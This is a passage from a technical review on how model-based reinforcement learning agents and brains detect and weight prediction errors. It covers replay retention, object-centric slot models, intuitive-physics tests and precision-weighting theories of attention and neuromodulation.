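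The paper's solution is to delete only old samples that are near new ones. This removes outdated rewards at the first target but keeps the data about the second. With this change, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the best possible return. In a small grid version of the test, a simpler agent adapted with about 25,600 stored samples, while the best ordinary store failed even with 1.8 million.

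The agent learns which states are neighbours from random movement at the start of training and does not update this afterwards. That works when only rewards change, but a new wall could put two former neighbours far apart. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that the regular PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again, and proposed using separate models for different parts of the environment instead.

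### Comparing the remedies

An agent can keep a second model that is unfiltered, test itself regularly, or store its raw data. The table shows what each remedy should do in the two examples. These entries are deductions, not experimental results.

| Remedy | The light starts to matter | The unused motor weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, unfiltered model | finds the new rule if it has kept the light | finds nothing | training and running another model |
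| Regular test actions | produce useful data, but the filtered model can't use them | find the fault if a test covers that motor | time, wear and the risk of an accident |
| Stored raw frames and rewards | let a new encoder learn the rule | contain no trace of the fault | storage and retraining |

The second model only has to predict reward, not support planning. If it predicts reward better than the filtered model, the filter has probably removed something useful. In the light example, the second model's error would be 0 and the filtered model's would be 0.25. But the second model may drop the light too. It is trained to reconstruct images, and a light that covers four pixels contributes as little to its loss as the ball in Pong.

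MIST-WM contains a less filtered latent state, so an agent could learn a new mask without starting again. Feng and colleagues also make the agent try informative behaviours at the start of each new task, and they let the latent state grow if the task involves new variables. However, the agent has to know that a new task has begun. Likewise, ConfigWM needs someone to notice that the light matters and rewrite the description.

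Even without such knowledge, the agent can use stored frames to test whether anything in the raw images predicts the filtered model's reward errors. In the example, the error at the left goal is always +0.5 on green and −0.5 on red. After ten episodes, an unrelated feature that randomly took one of two values would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching this pattern. If all 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour image varied independently in this way, about 12 would match by luck. After 30 episodes, the chance of even one lucky match would be about 1 in 90,000. A million frames of this size take up about 12 gigabytes and cover 28 hours at ten frames a second.

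Frames from before the change show a reward of 1 for both colours, so the agent should relearn rewards from recent episodes. It can still learn how objects move from older ones. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the dynamics change, the usefulness of old data depends on how large the change is and how the dynamics vary over time.

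Old data also matter if an earlier task might return. *ARROW* (2026) changes how DreamerV3 stores its experience, so that the stored samples better represent everything the agent has done. The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reports that, with the same amount of memory, this method preserved performance on earlier Atari games better than ordinary DreamerV3.

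*Latent learning* (2025) describes classic experiments in which rats exploring a maze appeared to learn things that were irrelevant to their current goals but could be useful later. The paper argues that a memory of individual experiences helps because it can be searched again for a new purpose, whereas slower learning may be tied to the task at hand. A robot can relearn from stored frames only if they include the feature that now matters, so they would not help if the light had always been outside the camera's view.

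## Can the error be traced to the object that changed?

When the model car drove with socks on its rear wheels, the error in one sensor reading rose sharply, but averaging it with the others hid the increase. A camera frame has many more parts to average over. For example, the V-JEPA models in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) divide the picture into a 14 by 14 grid, so the error at one moment is an average over 196 patches. If an agent could trace the error to a single object, it might notice changes that the average hides.

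### How averaging hides a local change

If the errors of the 196 patches are independent and each is measured in standard deviations from its usual level, their mean has a standard deviation of 1/√196, or about 0.071. When one patch's error rises 10 standard deviations above its usual level, the mean rises by 10/196, or about 0.051. That is about 0.7 of the mean's standard deviation, well within its normal variation.

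The largest of the 196 errors recovers the signal, but it needs a higher threshold because each patch adds a chance of a false alarm. To keep the false alarm rate at 5% per frame, each patch may exceed the threshold only about 0.026% of the time. For normally distributed errors, this raises the threshold from 1.64 for a single patch to about 3.5, which is still far below an error of 10.

However, testing only the largest error works poorly for a change that affects everything slightly. The table gives the chance of an alarm in one frame, with both tests set to a 5% false alarm rate.

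| Change | Test on the mean error | Test on the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| One patch rises by 10 standard deviations | 18% | almost 100% |
| Every patch rises by 0.5 standard deviations | almost 100% | 25% |

An agent can run both tests with little loss of sensitivity. If each test is allowed to raise false alarms in 2.5% of frames, the threshold for the largest error rises only from about 3.5 to 3.65. Neighbouring patches in real images tend to have correlated errors, so the agent should set its thresholds from recordings of normal frames.

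Averaging over objects also hides the error on the ones that moved. In *Modeling What Changes* (Gote, 2026), a model predicts which of three to eight objects on a table will move after a push, and copies the positions of the rest. With five objects, its average error was 0.104, slightly better than the 0.107 from predicting that nothing moves. But its error on the objects that moved was 0.426, roughly the same as predicting no movement. The model was good at predicting which objects would move, but had learned little about where they would go.

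### How a model divides a scene into objects

Objects rarely line up with a grid of patches, and they move between patches. Object-centric world models therefore represent a scene with a small set of vectors called slots, and training encourages each slot to represent one object. Most of these models learn to find objects without labels, by making the slots compete to represent parts of the image.

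Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, use a common form of this competition. The model scores how well each patch matches each slot, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 for every patch:

αₙⱼ = exp(scoreₙⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(scoreₙᵢ)

Here αₙⱼ is the share of patch n that goes to slot j, and the sum runs over all the slots. If a patch has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three slots, the first slot gets 79% of it. Each slot then moves towards the average of the patches, weighted by its shares, and the scores and shares are recalculated. If the first slot's score rises to 5, its share grows to 99%. During training, the slots together have to reconstruct the encodings of all the patches, so they have to cover the whole picture.

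A dynamics model then predicts the next slots from the current ones and the action. *Slot-MPC* (2026) uses such a model to plan the movements of simulated robots. Objects affect one another, so the prediction for each slot has to account for the others. Wen and colleagues model each slot's own movement in one branch of their network and interactions in another.

To calculate an error, the agent also has to match each predicted slot with an observed one. Some encoders learn to keep the same object in the same slot. With others, the agent has to search for the pairing with the smallest total distance between predicted and observed slots, which can hide a real change. If two blocks swap places and their slots mostly encode position, the best pairing matches each block's prediction with the other block's observed slot, and the error almost disappears.

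### The error of one object

Once the slots are matched, the latent error of object k is the distance between its predicted and observed slots, ‖ẑₖ − zₖ‖². Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, define a version in pixels:

Eₖ = Σ [(I − R̂) × Mₖ]² / Σ Mₖ

I is the actual frame, R̂ is the predicted frame, and Mₖ is a mask that is close to 1 where the model predicts object k will appear and close to 0 elsewhere. The sums run over all pixels. Dividing by the mask's area prevents an object's error from being small just because the object is small. Lu and colleagues' extra loss for the ball in Pong does the same, but they had to specify the ball, whereas this model learns its masks from video.

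Traub and colleagues tested the measure on videos in which two objects pass behind a screen and only one comes out. The highest error among the tracked objects rose when the missing object should have reappeared (p = 0.047), and more clearly when the screen fell and revealed nothing (p < 0.001). Between these two moments, the model tended to represent the object as stopped behind the screen, which may explain why the first rise was weaker.

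A slot's prediction error can show whether an object behaved normally only if the slot is still tracking that object. Traub and colleagues' model can rely on its own prediction instead of camera input while an object is out of sight, and 96.6% of its slots successfully tracked their objects past the screen. For two other slot models, SAVi and G-SWM, the figures were 3.2% and 7.1%.

### ADEPT and PLATO

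Earlier programs avoided some of these difficulties by building in knowledge about objects. ADEPT, which Smith et al. (2019) introduced in *Modeling Expectation Violation*, converts each frame into a list of objects with rough shapes and positions. A hand-built physics simulator moves many slightly different versions of the list forward in time, and the program measures how poorly they match the objects it detects next. Its score for a video is the highest surprise at any moment, not the average.

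Across eight kinds of impossible event, such as objects vanishing behind a screen, ADEPT gave the impossible video a higher score than its possible counterpart in 79% of comparisons. Three networks without object representations did so in 47% to 63%. ADEPT was weakest when an object seemed to have passed through a wall. In one failure, it detected the object correctly on the far side, but its estimate of the object's position stayed on the near side. Because the two positions were close together, ADEPT treated the difference as a small perceptual error. An error can therefore be traced to the right object and still be too small if it measures distance but ignores the wall in between.

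Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, replaced the simulator with a learned model called PLATO. They gave it each object's true outline and correctly matched the objects between frames, so it had to learn only how objects look, move and interact. For comparison, they trained a "flat" model that represented the whole scene with one vector, the same size as PLATO's object vectors combined.

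| Physical principle | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects keep their direction unless something deflects them | 73% | 69% |
| Objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep their properties, such as shape | 66% | 49% |

Each percentage is the share of test sets in which the impossible videos had the higher error, so guessing would score 50%. The results are good evidence that dividing a scene into objects can improve a model's predictions, but not that measuring each object's error separately helps, because Piloto and colleagues added up the squared pixel error over the whole frame and video. The advantage may also depend on how much the test videos differ from the training videos, since the gap between the two kinds of model was much smaller in preliminary experiments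 with more similar training videos.

### Measuring surprise at the right place and time

Xu and Cai tested the effect of location directly, using models without slots. For each pair of possible and impossible videos, they marked the moment when the relevant object first differed and the patches where it differed. They subtracted the possible video's latent error from the impossible video's, once over the whole scene and once over only the marked patches. A positive result counted as correct.

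The two measures were compared on 150 pairs from the dataset made for PLATO, using an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on videos from cameras worn by young children.

| | Whole scene correct | Whole scene wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked patches correct** | 47 | 24 |
| **Marked patches wrong** | 19 | 60 |

The verdict based on error at the violation differed from the verdict based on the whole-scene average in 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In one pair, the error at the violation was higher for the impossible video by 0.069, but the whole-scene average was lower by 0.017. In another, the error at the violation was lower for the impossible video, but unrelated background differences made the whole-scene verdict correct. So a correct whole-scene verdict doesn't show that the model reacted to the violation.

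The local verdict was correct for 47% of the pairs and the whole-scene verdict for 44%. Both are below chance, so the disagreement does not show that the local verdict is better. Agreement between the two verdicts fell from about 89% at the start of training to 59%, then returned to about 89%.

Localising the error helped some models and hurt others. In tests of continuous paths, accuracy rose from about 68% to 73% for a large V-JEPA model trained on two million videos, but fell from about 80% to 54% for a smaller one trained on another set of children's videos. The smaller model's high score apparently came mostly from errors elsewhere in the scene. In tests of whether moving objects keep their direction, all four models scored below 50% with either measure.

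Measuring the error where the object changed doesn't help if the error there responds to something else, such as motion. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models had a lower error for the impossible video than for the possible one in the exact place where the impossible event happened. Xu and Cai suggest that the object's movement in the possible video may have raised the error, though they haven't tested this. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in films where an object impossibly leaves a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion in the film and never the moment people rated as surprising.

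A robot would also have to find the relevant patches itself. Xu and Cai could mark them because they had both versions of each event. A robot sees only what happened, so it would need slots or some other way of outlining objects.

### New shapes and colours

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, trained a slot-based world model on Push-T and then changed the colour, size or shape of the objects. The model succeeded in about 85% of trials in the original environment. When objects changed colour, its performance held up best, DINO-WM did moderately worse, and LeWorldModel's performance collapsed. The slots may not explain much of this robustness, because the slot model and DINO-WM rely on similar pretrained image features.

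When the shape of an object changed, every model failed. A T-shaped block that becomes a square touches the pusher differently, so the old predictions about its movement are wrong. A per-object error ought to reveal such a consequential change, since it belongs to one visible object. But Nazirjonov and colleagues measured task success, not whether the prediction error for the block's slot rose.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps and can respond to a change in a single object. The agent sorts objects into types by colour and shape, and describes their movement with a shared set of patterns, such as falling or bouncing. If no existing type or pattern explains an observation well enough, the agent adds a new one. In principle, a new type indicates a change in appearance, and a new pattern indicates a change in movement.

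In a test on the game Explode, the objects changed colour or shape at step 5,000. The agent still recognised the reshaped objects and played on as before. It correctly identified which objects had changed colour, but it treated them as new types and relearned how they moved, even though their movements hadn't changed, so its score dipped before recovering. Telling the agent in advance to identify objects by shape alone restored its performance, but this requires someone to know that colour won't matter.

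### When the wrong object gets the error

Tracing an error to a slot is useful only if the slot stays with its object. When a robot's arm passes in front of a block, the block's slot can switch to a visible patch of the arm. The block then seems to have jumped, and its error rises although the block has not changed. *iSEE* (2026) proposes detecting when an object is hidden by comparing the slot's current attention with its past attention, then pausing updates to the slot until the object reappears.

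Slots can also divide the scene badly. The model in *HCLSM* (2026) had 32 slots for a Push-T scene with three objects, and it split each object across several of them. An error in predicting the block's movement would then spread over several slots. The opposite problem appeared in Nazirjonov and colleagues' cube task, where the robot arm shared a slot with its shadow. If someone moved a lamp, the change in the shadow could raise that slot's error even though the arm worked perfectly.

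Usual measures of slot quality may not reveal such problems, because they also average over the scene. On Push-T, planning success correlated strongly with slot quality (0.96). But on the cube task, the large arm dominated the scores, and the small cube the robot had to move contributed little.

Even with perfect slots, the largest error after a collision can be in the wrong object's slot. Suppose a push normally moves a block 4 cm and leaves it 3 cm short of a ball. Someone oils the table under the block, and the same push moves it 6 cm. At the next step, the model predicts that the block will stay still, but it slides another centimetre and knocks the ball 3 cm.

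| | Block's error | Ball's error |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Second step | 1 cm | 3 cm |

The ball has the largest error, although neither the ball nor the table under it has changed. The order of the errors is a better clue here, because the block's error came first, but it fails if the collision happens out of sight. *X-VoE* (2023) includes events in which an object seems to move strangely because it has hit a hidden ball, so the only visible error is for an object that is behaving normally.

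An error in predicting an object's motion may come from a change in the surface beneath it. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot that pushes a box straight ahead. In one test a hidden weight shifts the box's centre of mass, and in another a cloth lies under half of the box's track. Either change can make the box turn when pushed, so the error would appear in the box's predicted motion in both tests. But a robot that attributed the cloth's effect to the box would make wrong predictions once the box had left the cloth, or when the robot pushed something else across the cloth.

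Stronger gravity affects every object that can fall, so the error may not stand out in any single slot. The average over slots is then the better signal, as it was for the 196 patches. Dimmer lighting can also slightly raise the error of every slot, so a widespread error doesn't show that the physics has changed.

### A located error may still not matter

Suppose a mug slides off the far corner of the table while a robot is pushing a block towards its target. The mug's slot has a large prediction error, which the agent can trace to the mug and to the moment it fell, but the error is irrelevant to the task. Slots group patches by how they look and move, so they don't indicate which object the reward depends on.

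That information has to come from a reward model or a value function. AXIOM, for example, has a separate component that learns how rewards depend on objects, their distances from each other and the agent's actions. In one game it learned to predict a penalty where the ball gets past the player.

An agent with a value function could test each object in turn. It would start from the predicted scene, replace one object's slot with what it observed, and calculate how much the value changes:

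Δₖ = V(predicted scene with the observed slot k) − V(predicted scene)

On the oiled table, the block stopped where the value is about 0.66 instead of the predicted 0.9, so its Δ is −0.24. The mug's Δ is 0, however far the mug has fallen. Wang and colleagues weighted the numbers in their gridworld in a similar way, but they had the exact values, and their estimated weights were poor. None of the experiments with slots described here tested this calculation. It would also miss anything the value function ignores, so the mug's Δ would stay at 0 even if the robot's next job were to fetch it.

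## How do theories of the brain weight prediction errors?

A person who hears a thud in a quiet house may get up to look, but would probably ignore the same thud on a building site. Predictive processing theories try to explain such differences. According to these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its estimates of what is happening. How much an error changes those estimates depends on its precision, a measure of how reliable it is. Critics object that an error can be reliable without being important.

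### Weighting errors by reliability

Precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4. If errors follow a normal distribution, the best way to combine an old estimate with a new observation is

new estimate = old estimate + [sensory precision / (sensory precision + prior precision)] × error

Prior precision is the precision of the old estimate. Suppose someone reaching for a glass expects it to be 30 cm away, with a prior precision of 1, but it looks 32 cm away. In daylight, vision might have a precision of 4. The 2 cm error then has a weight of 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 31.6 cm. In near darkness, with a sensory precision of 0.25, the weight is 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2, and the estimate moves only to 30.4 cm.

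*Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* compares this kind of weighting to the Kalman gain, which engineers use to combine predictions with noisy measurements. Variance normalisation in machine learning also discounts noisy errors, but it doesn't account for the reliability of the old estimate, which increases as evidence accumulates. After one look in daylight, the estimate of the glass's position has a precision of 1 + 4 = 5, so the error from a second look has a weight of only 4/9, or about 0.44.

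The brain also has to learn the precisions, since, as *Bayesian theories of consciousness* points out, they are not given in advance. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* describes a simplified way to do this by minimising a quantity called free energy. For a single error e with precision ω, it is

F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

This is the Gaussian loss that machine-learning models use to learn the size of their errors, with ω in place of 1/σ². Minimizing it sets the precision, ω, to 1 divided by the average squared error. Theorists usually identify precision with the gain of the neurons that signal prediction errors, meaning how strongly these neurons respond to a given input.

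### Attention as a change in precision

If precision determines how much influence an error has, attention might be the process of adjusting precision. Feldman and Friston (2010) developed this proposal in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have defended it. On this view, someone listening to one speaker in a crowded room gives high precision to errors about that voice and low precision to errors about the others.

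Psychologists often study attention with the Posner task, in which an arrow shows where a target will probably appear. People respond faster when the arrow is right than when it is wrong. Feldman and Friston proposed that the arrow leads the brain to expect precise signals from the side it points to, so errors from that side have more influence. They supported this account with simulations of neurons, covering attention to a location and competition between stimuli. The simulations show that changes in precision could produce these effects, but not that the brain produces them this way.

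### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

A large error can be ordinary bad luck or a sign that the rules have changed. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, call the known unreliability of a prediction "expected uncertainty". "Unexpected uncertainty" arises when an observation strongly violates learned expectations. Someone who follows the weather forecast knows it is sometimes wrong and keeps using it after an ordinary mistake. If the forecast suddenly becomes much less reliable, perhaps because of El Niño, they may start to rely on other information.

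Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain chemical acetylcholine (ACh) signals expected uncertainty and another, norepinephrine (NE, also called noradrenaline), signals unexpected uncertainty. They illustrated the idea with a version of the Posner task that has five coloured arrows. Only one colour predicts the target's location, and the experimenter can change the predictive colour without warning.

Suppose the arrow that a person has been relying on points the wrong way. In the model, ACh is the estimated probability that the relevant arrow is wrong, and NE is the probability that the relevant colour has changed. If the colour has changed, the old arrow is wrong half the time by chance. A change is therefore the more likely explanation when 0.5 × NE > ACh × (1 − NE), which gives Yu and Dayan's rule:

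NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If the relevant arrow is wrong only 1% of the time, the model infers that the colour has changed once NE exceeds about 2%. If the arrow is wrong 30% of the time, NE has to exceed 37.5%. A single wrong arrow can therefore be enough evidence of a change when the arrow is reliable, but not when it is often wrong.

A surprise in a stable setting should also raise the learning rate, which is how far each new error moves an estimate. After 200 trials under the same rule, an average of past outcomes has a learning rate of about 1/200. If the rule has changed, those outcomes are out of date, and the average should restart with a learning rate close to 1. In the precision formula, a suspected change lowers the prior precision. If sensory precision is 0.25, lowering prior precision from 1 to 1/16 raises the weight of an error from 0.2 to 0.8.

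Known noise has the opposite effect because it lowers the precision of each observation. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) explains that when outcomes vary a lot by chance, each one carries little information, so it is better to learn slowly from many of them.

Drug experiments fit parts of the theory. In the Posner task, the arrow affected response times less under nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, and more under scopolamine, which blocks it. When the useful cues in a maze suddenly changed from spatial to visual, rats with raised noradrenaline learned the new cues sooner. Yu and Dayan reproduced both results in simulations. They point out that extra noradrenaline would not speed up learning in general, since it could also make rats abandon a rule that still worked.

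When Yu and Dayan halved norepinephrine in their model, the model kept relying on the old arrow after a change. Halving acetylcholine made it treat too many chance errors as changes. Halving both did less harm than halving either alone, although the model still had more false alarms than normal.

*Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* (2016) tested drugs that block noradrenaline, acetylcholine or dopamine receptors in 128 healthy volunteers. The results supported roles for noradrenaline in learning about unexpected changes and for acetylcholine in deciding whether uncertainty comes from chance or from a new context. *How uncertain are you?* (2023) found that unexpected uncertainty led to a sustained increase in pupil size, but that noise made real changes harder to detect. The two kinds of uncertainty therefore interacted, as expected from Yu and Dayan's rule, in which acetylcholine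 sets the threshold for noradrenaline.

Assigning one chemical to each kind of uncertainty is probably too simple. *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that serotonin and dopamine also help adjust learning rates. Yu and Dayan acknowledge that their acetylcholine signal is also a simplification because it combines irreducible noise with ignorance that more experience would remove. The boundary between expected and unexpected uncertainty can also move as people learn. For example, someone who knows about El Niño can expect the forecast to get worse when it arrives.

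### Errors about events and errors about reward

The brain may also compute separate prediction errors for what happens and for how rewarding it is. *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 18 people in a brain scanner. In each trial, participants saw an image, pressed a left or right button, and then saw one of two other images, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A second button press led to one of three final images.

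For the first 80 trials, the participants pressed the buttons they were told to and received no rewards. They then learned that the final images were worth 0, 10 or 25 cents, and chose freely for another 80 trials. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 chose the better button. Someone who had learned only from rewards would have had no basis for this choice, so the participants had apparently learned which images followed which.

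Gläscher and colleagues defined the state prediction error as 1 minus the participant's estimated probability of the image that appeared. If that probability was 0.3, the error was 0.7. The learning rate that best fitted the participants' choices was 0.21, so the estimate then rose to 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.7, or about 0.45. They also calculated the TD error, which neuroscientists usually call the reward prediction error.

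State errors were related to activity in parts of the parietal cortex and the lateral prefrontal cortex, while TD errors were related to activity in the ventral striatum. The state-error signal appeared even in unrewarded trials, when the TD error was always zero. Participants with a stronger state-error signal in the right parietal cortex during those trials tended to make better choices once rewards were available (a correlation of 0.57).

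The state-error signal might simply reflect attention to unexpected images, and Gläscher and colleagues concede that their design can't definitively rule this out. But unexpected rewards should attract at least as much attention, and the size of the TD error explained activity in the parietal region less well than the state error did.

Later work made the separation look less complete. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) found that the signal in the ventral striatum also reflected predictions made with a model of the task. This suggests that the brain uses its knowledge of what follows what when it calculates reward errors. *Short-term reward experience biases inference despite dissociable neural correlates* (2017) found that the signals for changes in a model and for reward errors were largely separate, with some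 overlap.

### Surprises that should and should not change beliefs

A large prediction error isn't always a reason to learn. In *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, O’Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013) asked 17 people to look as quickly as possible at dots that appeared on a circle. Coloured dots appeared near the same place for 10 to 20 trials, then changed colour and moved to a new area. A quarter of all dots were grey and could appear anywhere. Participants knew that a new colour meant a new area and that grey dots didn't help predict where later dots would appear.

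O'Reilly and colleagues measured surprise as surprisal, which is higher for less probable dot positions. They measured updating as the KL divergence between the predictions for future dots before and after the new dot. A grey dot in an unexpected place had high surprisal but caused no updating, while the first dot of a new colour was usually high on both measures. DreamerV3's KL surprise would probably be high for both kinds of dot, because it measures how much an image changes the estimate of the current state, which includes the dot's position.

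Participants took longer to look at both kinds of unexpected dot, but their speed was back to normal on the next trial, so they had learned from the new colours and ignored the positions of the grey dots. Activity in the posterior parietal cortex was related to surprise, and was also higher when people responded more slowly. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the front of the brain, was related to updating. The parietal cortex may therefore help to redirect the eyes, and the anterior cingulate may help to revise predictions.

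The experiment doesn't show how the brain works out which surprises matter, because the colours told participants. Other experiments have also produced conflicting results about the anterior cingulate. According to *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, its activity reflected updating in two studies but surprise in a third, which found no brain region that signalled only updating.

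The timing of brain activity provides some further support for the distinction. *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* used scalp electrodes to record responses to sequences of touch stimuli. A signal related to surprise began about 70 milliseconds after a stimulus, while one related to updating appeared between 140 and 180 milliseconds. We would expect this order if the brain registers a surprise before it determines how much to learn from it.

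### Does dopamine signal only reward?

The best-known error signal in the brain comes from dopamine neurons. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes monkey recordings published in the 1990s. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward did not arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. A TD error behaves the same way, and many later experiments have found this pattern.

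A TD error should not change when one event replaces another of equal value. However, *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features* (Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues, 2017) reports that dopamine neurons responded to unexpected sensory features of a reward. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (2024) reports such responses in rats and humans when the type of reward changed but its value did not.

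In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) gave no reward in the first stage of their experiment. They repeatedly presented 14 rats with two pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, and measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens. At first, all four cues produced similar dopamine responses. The responses shrank with repetition, but those to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further.

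Familiarity alone can't explain why the response to B and D had shrunk. Costa and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the cues in another five rats. The response returned as soon as B and D appeared without warning, although they were as familiar as before.

The neutral pairings later became useful. Costa and colleagues taught the original rats that B led to food, then presented all four cues again. Rats with normal brain function checked the food port more during A than during C, although A had never come before food. They had apparently combined what they already knew, that A led to B, with the new knowledge that B led to food. In other rats, the researchers temporarily inactivated part of the orbitofrontal cortex before this test. These rats still responded more to B than to D, but did not respond more to A than to C.

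Other recent work defends the view that dopamine signals errors about reward. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues recorded dopamine in mice while weakening the relationship between a cue and a reward. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the dopamine signals matched TD errors after accounting for the mice's beliefs about the task.

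Qian and colleagues' findings don't directly contradict those of Costa and colleagues, because the first stage of the Costa study had no rewards. Dopamine might signal TD errors when reward is involved and also respond to errors about neutral events. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) notes that individual dopamine neurons often carry both reward and non-reward signals at once. If so, a rise in dopamine would not by itself show that an unexpected event mattered for reward.

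### Reliable errors that do not matter

Precision, like a standardised residual, doesn't measure how much an error matters. If the brain weighted errors by precision, the colour of a freshly painted sign would influence a hiker more than a faint rustle that might be a snake. *The Many Faces of Attention* (2020) reviews the objection that precision can't explain why people attend to things they associate with reward or punishment.

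In *Attention in the predictive mind*, Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017) accept that the precision account explains several features of attention but argue that it can't explain others, including voluntary attention. For example, someone can choose to study a blurred photograph in the corner of a page and ignore a sharp one in the middle, although the sharp one provides more precise signals. In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, Clark (2017) replies that this objection fails because it doesn't analyse the origins of voluntary attention.

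Other defenders distinguish precision from the choice of where to look. *A World Unto Itself* describes precision as a property of sensory data, while the value of looking somewhere depends on how much uncertainty it would remove. In *The fetus/infant* (2026), preferences enter the theory when the brain chooses an action. The brain compares possible actions by their expected free energy, which depends on how well each action would bring about preferred outcomes and how much it would reduce uncertainty. The hiker may therefore look towards the rustle because its source is uncertain and because the hiker strongly prefers to avoid snakes.

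This reply explains importance through preferences rather than the precision of the errors. It also seems less suited to cases where the rustle captures the hiker's attention before any decision about where to look. *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* (2026) describes orienting movements and shifts of attention as responses to errors that the brain can't readily resolve. That might explain why the hiker turns towards a rustle, but an equally puzzling noise from something harmless should have the same effect.

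*What is to be Done?*, a comment on Clark's work, argues that reward is hard to leave out of theories based on prediction errors. It adds that expectations about reward are also predictions, which the brain corrects with prediction errors. Such a theory can therefore include importance, as long as some of its predictions are about reward.

### Indirect evidence and flexible explanations

Much of the evidence for precision signals in people is indirect. Brain scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, not the gain of individual neurons. Researchers also use pupil size as a sign of activity in the locus coeruleus, a small region that releases noradrenaline, but the strength of that relationship is disputed. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (2016) notes that locus coeruleus activity is hard to identify with standard brain imaging.

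Pupil measurements are also awkward for the noradrenaline theory. O'Reilly and colleagues found that surprise made people's pupils larger but updating made them smaller. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test with 18 people and a task that required no eye movements. Theories that link noradrenaline to learning would tend to predict larger pupils during updating. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the first dot of a new colour reduced uncertainty because it showed people where to expect the next dots.

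That may be right, but such explanations make the general theory hard to test. If researchers can choose the precisions after seeing a response, they can explain any weight between 0 and 1. For example, if someone moves their estimate of the glass's position to 31.6 cm, researchers can say the person trusted their eyes, and if the estimate moves to 30.4 cm, they can say the person didn't.

Models that specify the uncertainties in advance are easier to test. O'Reilly and colleagues, for example, calculated surprise and updating from the positions of the dots, not from the brain activity they wanted to explain. Yu and Dayan's model makes the risky prediction that reducing both acetylcholine and noradrenaline can do less harm than reducing only one. They cite experiments in which a drug that lowers noradrenaline relieved learning and memory problems caused by damage to the acetylcholine system.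 But those experiments were published before the model, so they are weaker evidence than a new test would be.
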